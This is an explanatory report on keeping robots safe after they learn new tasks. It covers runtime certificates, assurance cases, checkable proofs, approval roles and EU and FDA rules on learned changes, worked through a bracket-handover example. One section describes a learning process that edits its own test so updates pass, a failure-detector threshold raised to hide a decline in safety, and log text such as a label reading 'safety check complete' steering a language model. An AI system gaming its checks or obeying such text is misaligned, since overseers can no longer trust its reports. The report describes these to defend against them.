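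1. The arm may carry the bracket at up to 0.8 metres per second and hand it over **if** the edge has its cover, the arm can stop from that speed within 0.3 seconds, and the area scanner guarantees to detect a person 0.99 metres away.
2. The arm may carry the bracket at up to 0.54 metres per second and hand it over **if** the same conditions hold, except that a stop from 0.8 metres per second may take up to 0.5 seconds.
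3. The arm may leave the bracket on a tray behind a barrier, with no further conditions.

The software selects the highest-ranked guarantee whose conditions are all true. It would select the second guarantee for the heavier bracket, and the third if the cover were missing.

The method suits equipment from different makers. In one example, a baler controls the speed and steering of a tractor that another company built. The two companies can't test every pairing, so each machine carries a certificate, and software combines the certificates when the farmer connects the machines. The baler gets full automation only if the tractor has strong enough protection against moving off unexpectedly. Away from houses, where bystanders are less likely, a lower level of protection is enough. The check takes place while the machines are standing still, so there is time to do it properly and the farmer can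 confirm some points by hand. A newly taught handover can also be checked this way, before the robot starts moving.

Schneider and Trapp show how to specify these certificates, turn them into models a machine can run, and evaluate them during operation. Certified parts can still be dangerous in combination, so the method also needs checks on the combined system.

For learned tasks, the main restriction is that a certificate can only cover changes anticipated when it was written. It could include the condition "the policy has passed 299 trials", but the method provides no way to check whether those trials were representative.

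### Validating a change before the robot uses it

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, is developing robots that adapt when something unexpected happens. Such systems often use a loop that monitors the robot, analyses any problem, plans a response and executes it. RoboSAPIENS adds a step between planning and execution, called "Legitimate", in which software validates the planned change.

One intended use is taking apart old laptops. If a screw won't come out, the robot analyses the cause and plans to change its tool or apply force differently. It tests the new plan in simulation before touching the laptop again.

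The design also places a "trustworthiness checker" between the loop and the robot's controller, because the assumptions used in validation could be wrong. The checker can require a certificate showing that validation took place. It must also approve any experiment before the loop runs it on the real robot. For the bracket arm, one such experiment would be a timed stop with a new load, and the checker could make sure that nobody was nearby.

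The project has described four industrial uses and a small demonstration robot, but it presents the method as a proposal and gives no measured results. It doesn't show how often the new step would catch a dangerous plan or reject a harmless one. For the handover, both rates would depend on how well the simulator reproduced contact and friction.

### Finding what a change invalidates

When a robot changes, somebody has to find every claim that depended on its old state. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes machine-readable labels for this purpose. A label can link a claim to a runtime monitor, set the lowest acceptable confidence in the claim, or record the estimated cost of renewing its evidence. If the monitor detects a violation, or confidence falls below the limit, the software reopens the claim.

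After an update, an impact analysis classifies claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. The team then renews the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, prioritizing them by the effort required and their importance to safety. Software can rerun proofs that need little computation, while people review high-stakes claims.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have demonstrated only the design-time phase. Their example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It slows down if the dose rate passes one threshold and stops for retrieval if it passes a higher one. They modelled the mission in PRISM, which calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. When the required properties or PRISM's results change, their software rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance argument. They still link results from RoboChart, their other verification tool, by hand.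 The demonstration did not include a monitor reopening a claim during operation.

Suppose a similar model of the bracket handover gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping each bracket. The chance of at least one drop in 100 handovers is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent. Retraining might raise the true drop rate to 1 in 50, which would make that chance 87 per cent, but the software would regenerate the argument only after someone had measured the new rate and entered it in the model.

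Retraining is a particular problem because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a network. Current practice is therefore to repeat the whole assessment. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, proposes keeping any evidence unaffected by a change. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers retrain part of a network and leave the rest fixed. If a team adds pictures of oily brackets to the training data, it has to justify the labels on the new pictures but may not need to re-examine the old ones.

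A process developed at the University of York starts by searching the assurance case for facts that would undermine it if they changed. Engineers then build monitors for those facts. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on adult voices needs a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, a person judges how it affects the assurance case. The remedy may be to restrict the system's use rather than retrain it.

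Picardi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this concept. It covers only offline retraining, and they say they have no strategy yet for partially re-assuring models that learn incrementally. A robot that learns one task after another at work may need such a strategy. The savings may also be smaller for a complete task than for a single component. Earlier tests of a network's fixed layers may still be valid, but the retrained layers can use their output differently, so the handover itself needs new trials.

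Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest reusing evidence that is still valid and focusing new trials on the claims in doubt, because full retesting takes time and carries its own risks. The table applies this approach to the bracket.

| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier bracket, same policy | Rules for sharp parts and checksums of the policy | Stopping time, separation distance, contact limits and handover trials |
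| Retrained policy | Brake tests and the hazards of the part | Trials of the handover and earlier tasks, and the failure detector's threshold |
| New camera | Brake tests and the hazards of the part | Position errors, handover trials and the failure detector's threshold |
| New fallback controller | The hazards of the part | Response time, recoverable states and the switch from the learned policy |

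Retraining a policy changes its internal numbers, so a failure detector that reads them needs recalibration afterwards. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising the detector's threshold just to reduce interruptions can hide a decline in safety.

### A certificate that a program can check

Rushby imagined software that would produce a certificate along with a new behaviour. The certificate would resemble a "proof object", which some theorem-proving programs produce so that a separate program can check the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, which can take a long search. The checker can therefore be small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, and they don't have to trust the program that found the proof.

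Take the claim that a section of the arm will miss the steel bin during one short movement. The planner encloses the space that the section sweeps in a capsule of radius r, whose centre line runs from p₁ to p₂. It then looks for a flat plane that separates the capsule from the bin. The certificate records the plane as a direction n, of length 1, and a number b. The checker only has to confirm that:

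n·p₁ + r < b, n·p₂ + r < b, and n·q > b for every corner q of the bin

The checker tests whether the whole capsule is on one side of the plane and the whole bin is on the other, which takes ten short calculations for a box-shaped bin with eight corners. If a fault in the planner produces a plane that cuts through the bin, the checker rejects the plane. But the proof applies only to the bin's recorded position. If somebody has moved the bin, the certificate still passes and the arm may hit the bin.

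For a learned policy, a certificate could prove properties of the software around the network. It could show that the safety filter caps every speed command, whatever the network outputs, or that a verified stop is available after every permitted step. These proofs would remain valid after the policy was retrained, as long as the filter, the arm and the proofs' assumptions stayed the same.

Methods for verifying neural networks can also prove some properties of the network itself, but only for mathematically defined ranges of inputs and outputs. For example, they might prove that the commanded speed stays below 0.8 metres per second for a given range of joint angles. It is much harder to prove that the gripper opens only when the worker is holding the blunt end, because nobody has a mathematical definition of every camera image that shows this. A certificate also can't prove that people have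 thought of every hazard.

Proofs can remain valid through some kinds of learning. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that revises models, control rules and proofs together, then discards models that turn out to be inconsistent during operation. Its safety result holds only if at least one of the candidate models is accurate. If the candidate models of the arm give stopping times of 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, but worn brakes have lengthened the real time to 0.7 seconds, the result no longer applies.

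### Keeping the test out of the learner's reach

A robot that improves itself needs a test to decide which updates to keep. If its learning process can alter that test, passing it means little. A poor test might count a handover as successful whenever the gripper ends up empty. Dropping a bracket would then pass, and training against this test could make the arm drop brackets sooner. A learning process that could edit the test might introduce such a flaw by keeping the edits that let more updates pass.

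Zhou and colleagues separate an internal verifier from an independent evaluator. The verifier is part of the robot's improvement procedure and selects which updates to keep in each round. The procedure may revise the verifier. The evaluator is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the procedure can't read, train on or modify either.

A team judges a revised verifier by using the independent evaluator to score the robots that result from the old and new versions. A verifier that accepts more updates isn't necessarily better. Zhou and colleagues also want the safety criteria for such a revision fixed before testing and kept where the new verifier can't change them.

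This protection requires more than restricting access to the evaluator's files. If the improvement procedure uses a language model to read logs or edit code, text in those logs can change what the model does. Zhou and colleagues say that such text must never be allowed to change the safety requirements or disable the means of stopping the robot. For example, a crate label reading "safety check complete" should not count as an approval. The evaluator should also have its own sensors where possible, because a robot's report that the bracket arrived safely may contain the error the test is meant to find.

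The survey also distinguishes accepting an update from releasing it. Once the verifier accepts an update, later learning builds on it. Release permits the robot to operate physically under stated conditions, and may cover only restricted trials. A factory could accept a new handover policy for further work in simulation while barring the real arm from using it. Before release, the team also has to assess the policy together with the sensors, monitor and fallback controller in the intended workplace, so a higher score from the independent evaluator would not be enough by itself.

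Zhou and colleagues found results mainly for individual safety components. There is little evidence on whether a robot stays safe when it repeatedly revises its own improvement procedure. Until there is more, a cautious factory would allow only people to change the gate and the tests used to decide on release.

### Who approves the task

For safety reasons, Trapp and Schneider prefer to leave as much responsibility as possible with human experts, although this makes a robot less adaptable. The table compares four possible approvers.

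| Approver | What it can judge well | Main weakness | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate | Measurements and fixed rules | It misses hazards that no rule covers | Familiar parts within tested limits |
| Operator | What she meant to teach and the current state of the workplace | She may have little training in risk assessment and be under pressure to keep working | Facts such as whether the cover is on |
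| Remote engineer | New hazards, failed checks and the effects of a change | The engineer sees only what the cameras and records show | New hazard rules and wider limits |
| Outside body | The gate and the general form of the argument | It is too slow to inspect every task | The gate, its rules and major changes to them |

An outside body would examine the gate and the slotted argument before the arm was taught either task. For the first handover of a sharp part, a remote engineer could review the assurance case after the worker had confirmed the cover. If the worker later taught the arm to hand over a smaller bracket with the same kind of cover, the gate could approve the task once she had confirmed the facts again. This example leaves open whether the law allows a factory to divide approval in this way.

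A second person should also approve any task the operator has taught. The operator knows the job best, but she may assume the robot's summary matches what she intended, and she has a reason to hurry because she wants the bracket.

### Records, expiry and withdrawal

Another engineer should be able to reconstruct an approval from its record, so the record has to identify the versions of the policy, prompts, stored skills and gate, as well as the part, gripper and workstation. It must also include the value in every slot and the name of each person who confirmed something. Zhou and colleagues recommend linking each version of a robot to the physical conditions, human interventions and outcomes behind its safety assessment.

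They also want logs to distinguish the actions a policy proposes from those the robot performs. If the safety filter corrects one handover in ten, the worker may see only smooth movements, even though the policy keeps proposing unsafe ones.

An approval should lapse as soon as one of its recorded conditions changes, for example when the arm gets a new gripper or a retrained policy. An expiry date helps with gradual changes. If wear lengthens the arm's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.33 seconds, the required distance for the original bracket grows from 0.99 to 1.05 metres. The part, policy and settings would still match the record, but timing a stop at each renewal would reveal the slower stop.

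The links between claims and evidence are especially useful when someone finds a mistake. If an engineer discovered a flaw in the template for sharp edges, the software could list every task that relied on it, and the gate could block those tasks from starting. Anyone nearby should be able to suspend an approval, but only someone with the authority to grant it should be able to restore it. If the arm is already handing a bracket to a worker when the approval is suspended, it may have to finish letting go before it stops, because freezing could leave the worker pulling on the bracket.

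Returning to an earlier policy does not always restore safety. Zhou and colleagues point out that it can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. If the gripper's pads have worn smooth, the earlier policy may drop brackets too, and its approval no longer applies.

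## What standards and law require when a robot learns after sale

A factory may lack the legal authority to approve a new task even if it has checked the task carefully. In the European Union, teaching a robot a new task does not automatically trigger a new legal assessment. Whether it does depends largely on whether the manufacturer planned for such tasks and what extra protection they need.

### ISO 10218 and what became of ISO/TS 15066

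In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, the specification that Eder and colleagues had read in draft. Most of its requirements are now in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of ISO's standard for installing industrial robots. ISO describes the specification as a complement to the new standard, and a robot maker writing in Machine Design (*Warning! Explicit Content*) expects it to become a separate standard "in due course".

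The conflict Eder and colleagues found between the draft and on-site learning remains. The application that the engineers validated includes the workpieces and the task program, so a worker who replaces boxes with brackets and teaches the arm a handover changes that application.

None of the standard's headings mentions machine learning, but several cover things that a new task can affect, including the payload setting, the parameters of the safety functions and the checks on contact limits. An engineer following the standard would have good reason to repeat those checks for a heavier bracket.

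Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine an arm with a gripper, sensors and a workstation. BSI defines the user as the entity responsible for using the application, and notes that a user can also hold other roles. On a reasonable reading, a factory that teaches its arm a new handover takes on the integrator's role for that change.

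ISO 10218-2 is voluntary, but if the EU lists it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European edition matches its clauses to the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no specific rules for a machine's learning phase. Following the standard would therefore not create a presumption that a learning robot meets the EU's newer rules on learning.

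Robots that must balance need additional rules. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, describes ISO 25785-1 as the first international safety standard for bipedal robots and says it covers only industrial workplaces. Kolhar, who tests humanoid robots at Figure AI, says it was published in May 2025, but that date is doubtful because ISO still listed the project as a draft later that year. A factory should check the standard's status in ISO's catalogue before relying on it.

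### How the EU Machinery Regulation treats learning

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Directive. A law passed in 2024 added emergency procedures to the Regulation, and the Digital Omnibus on AI amended it again in July 2026. Neither changed that date.

The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but it does not define the phrase. A policy that retrains itself at the factory is clearly included. A network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes is harder to classify. The Regulation's explanatory recitals exclude software that can't learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions, but a frozen network fits that description only in part. A robot that learns a task from a video without changing its network's weights is probably included, because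 its behaviour still changes.

Several of the rules bear directly on new tasks:

- **Risk assessment.** The manufacturer must assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- **Task and space.** The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- **Safety settings.** The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. The machine and its operators must not be able to change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during learning.
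- **Correction.** It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

A manufacturer that sells a robot arm meant to learn handovers can foresee that some parts will be sharp, but not that a worker will choose this particular bracket. It can therefore assess types of parts, with limits on weight, speed and contact, much as in the envelope approach.

The rule about the defined task is harder to apply, because the European Union does not specify how broad a task may be. If the manufacturer defines it as "moving closed boxes", the arm must not perform a bracket handover, and a pre-execution gate could prevent it. If the definition is "handling parts", the handover is allowed, but the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards of handling almost anything. The sensible interpretation is that the manufacturer should define the task no more broadly than its risk assessment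 covers.

The rule about safety settings allows harmless changes. With the heavier bracket, the arm could increase its separation distance from 0.99 to 1.39 metres, but it could not learn to use a shorter distance than its stopping time requires, even if the extra stops often annoyed the workers.

The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its installed software or configuration.

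These records may not be enough to explain an accident. They would show when the safety filter stopped the arm, and probably that someone had retrained the policy. But the rules do not expressly require a record of the five demonstrations from which the arm learned to present the bracket sharp end first. A factory that wants to investigate such a mistake should keep the demonstrations too.

### Who is responsible when the application changes

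A robot arm sold without a specific application is "partly completed machinery" under EU law. Its maker must meet the relevant safety requirements and supply assembly instructions. The integrator usually becomes the legal manufacturer of the completed machine and has to assess all of it. This may include how a learned model trained by another company will evolve, which is difficult to assess without detailed information from that company.

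The factory that uses the machine can also become its manufacturer, by making what the European Union calls a "substantial modification". A change counts as one only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
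- That hazard or risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change must meet the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. These include a risk assessment, technical documentation, a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that the machine meets the legal requirements) and a signed declaration. If a worker teaches the task as part of her job, her employer is presumably responsible, though the Regulation doesn't address this case. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

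A new hazard alone therefore does not make a change substantial. Suppose the manufacturer never planned for sharp parts, but a plastic cover makes the bracket's edge harmless. The factory has not added a protective device or changed the safety control system, so the last condition is not met. The recitals describe the test more loosely, as a need for "new significant protective measures", but the definition in the articles is binding.

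The employer must still assess the handover under the EU's 1989 Framework Directive on workplace safety, which requires employers to assess risks to their workers and adapt their precautions when circumstances change. This assessment does not require a new declaration or an outside body, and it does not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility if a self-evolving arm was able to leave its defined task.

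Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They count as manufacturers if they modify a machine in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who adds a handover skill to a factory's robot arm could therefore take on duties that the factory would not incur by teaching the arm the same skill itself.

The hardest question is when a manufacturer has "foreseen or planned" a learned task. The phrase could broadly cover everything a robot might learn, since the manufacturer chose to sell a robot that learns, or narrowly cover only the tasks the manufacturer describes. The broad reading would make the rule nearly useless for learning robots. It also fits badly with the duty to assess foreseeable evolution, because a manufacturer can't claim both that it planned for a task and that the task's hazards were unforeseeable. A plan that covers types of task, with limits, avoids both problems.

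### Independent assessment of learned safety functions

In the European Union, manufacturers can assess most robot arms themselves. But when a system with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, the assessment must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. The notified body can examine a representative type, approve the manufacturer's quality system or examine an individual machine.

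Type examination works well when later machines match the examined type. Two robot arms with the same learned person detector may match on delivery but differ after a month of learning in different factories. The notified body would therefore have to examine the limits on what the detector can learn, as well as the version being tested. This follows from the purpose of the assessment, though the Regulation does not set out such a method.

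The European Union justifies independent assessment by citing these systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. The requirement covers the learning safety system, not the whole robot. If a manufacturer buys a component that a notified body has already assessed, building it into a machine doesn't by itself require a second independent assessment.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that under the EU's AI Act, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for automation does not qualify, even if it is part of a regulated product.

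By analogy, a policy that only moves brackets is not a safety component, even though it could hurt someone by moving badly. But if the risk assessment relies on that policy to slow the robot near a person's hand, the policy performs a safety function, whatever its provider calls it. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety filter separate from the learned policy and to prevent the filter from learning.

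### The AI Act's rule on predetermined changes

Article 43(4) of the AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. If the system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Because the rule covers performance, a provider could hardly predetermine a change by writing "the robot may learn new handovers". A more convincing description would limit the parts and the workplace, state how often the new policy may fail, and explain how the provider keeps the system within the law while it learns.

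The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), limits how far this rule matters for robots. It moves the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*), so most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machines. The stated reason for the move is to simplify the rules for machinery that uses AI (quoted in EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*).

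The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Article 43 of the AI Act is not on the list of provisions to carry over.

A robot manufacturer can't rely on the AI Act's exception for predetermined changes alone. The main test is whether a change is a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. The two rules may still lead to similar results, because both favour changes that the manufacturer planned and assessed. The AI Act also requires documentation to describe predetermined changes, so the Commission could bring that requirement into the machinery rules.

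From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour will govern learning robots. An arm that went on the market earlier can stay in use, but a factory that substantially modifies it after that date should expect to have to meet the new rules.

### Approving a method of change in advance

In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application for each one, as long as it follows the agreed method. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

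The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that the manufacturer describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes should be specific enough to test, and the device has to keep its intended use.

Under the guidance, these plans can cover changes that software makes automatically on site as well as changes that people make, and versions can differ between sites or patients. But the FDA has to authorise the plan first, and the manufacturer has to show that its method controls the additional risks. The guidance does not let a device change its own purpose.

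The FDA does not regulate factory robots, but by analogy, a plan of this kind for the bracket arm might look as follows.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the bracket arm |
|---|---|
| Intended changes | Retrain the handover policy for covered steel parts of up to 2 kg, at the same workstation |
| Protocol | Run 299 new trials with a dummy hand, retest the box-moving task and reject the update after any failure |
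| Impact assessment | Consider whether the update makes drops more likely, and whether the fixed safety filter still works with the new motion |

The FDA's approach is more explicit than the Machinery Regulation's because the FDA examines the method for making changes. In the EU, the manufacturer of an ordinary robot arm can itself plan the change and assess the plan. An outside body must take part only if the learning extends to a safety function.

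### The bracket handover under EU law

In the first version, only the task policy learns. The arm learns where to grasp the bracket, how to carry it and when to let go, while a fixed filter controls the arm's speed and distance from people. In the second version, the arm also has a learned hand detector that determines when the arm must stop, and the detector keeps learning from new images at the factory.

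The table applies the Machinery Regulation to both versions. It is an interpretation, and an authority or court could disagree with it.

| What happens | Substantial modification? | Who has to assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy learns a handover that the manufacturer planned for | No | The manufacturer, before sale; the factory checks that the task is within the instructions |
| The policy learns an unplanned handover, and a cover on the edge is enough protection | Probably not | The factory, as employer |
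| The policy learns an unplanned handover that needs a light curtain connected to the safety controls | Yes | The factory, as manufacturer, usually without a notified body |
| The manufacturer sells the arm with a hand detector that learns within set limits | No, while it stays within them | The manufacturer and a notified body, before sale |
| The factory adds a learning hand detector to make an unplanned handover safe | Yes | The factory, as manufacturer, with a notified body |

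The second row is the most awkward case. The factory may have no duty to repeat the conformity assessment, but if the manufacturer defined the arm's task as moving boxes, the arm should not have been able to perform the handover. The factory would be wise to ask the manufacturer to extend the intended use before anyone starts work.

The fourth row depends on limits that the detector can't cross. Suppose an update makes it better at recognising hands overall but worse at recognising hands in grey gloves. The average improvement would not make the update lawful, because the change could lead to a hazardous situation for a worker wearing them. The manufacturer could freeze the detector on site and test each new version centrally, or allow updates only after they pass a fixed test for every kind of glove in use.

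### The legal role of runtime evidence

EU law already requires manufacturers to keep runtime safety logs, but only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. The Commission must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale in the machinery requirements, which should provide more evidence from machines in use.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must assess a machine's conformity before it goes on the market or into service, involving a notified body where the law requires one. A pre-execution gate can enforce the limits that they have assessed. If a new task amounts to a substantial modification, the gate's approval can't replace the new assessment, although its measurements could form part of the evidence.

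Kolhar, who votes in an IEEE working group on verifying autonomous systems, wants robots that learn from people's corrections to be tested separately on whether they detect when they are uncertain and whether they learn safely from the correction. He also recommends recording and reviewing every human intervention. These are his personal views, not IEEE's. They concern how engineers should test a learning robot and don't address whether a regulator should accept the robot's own checks as approval.
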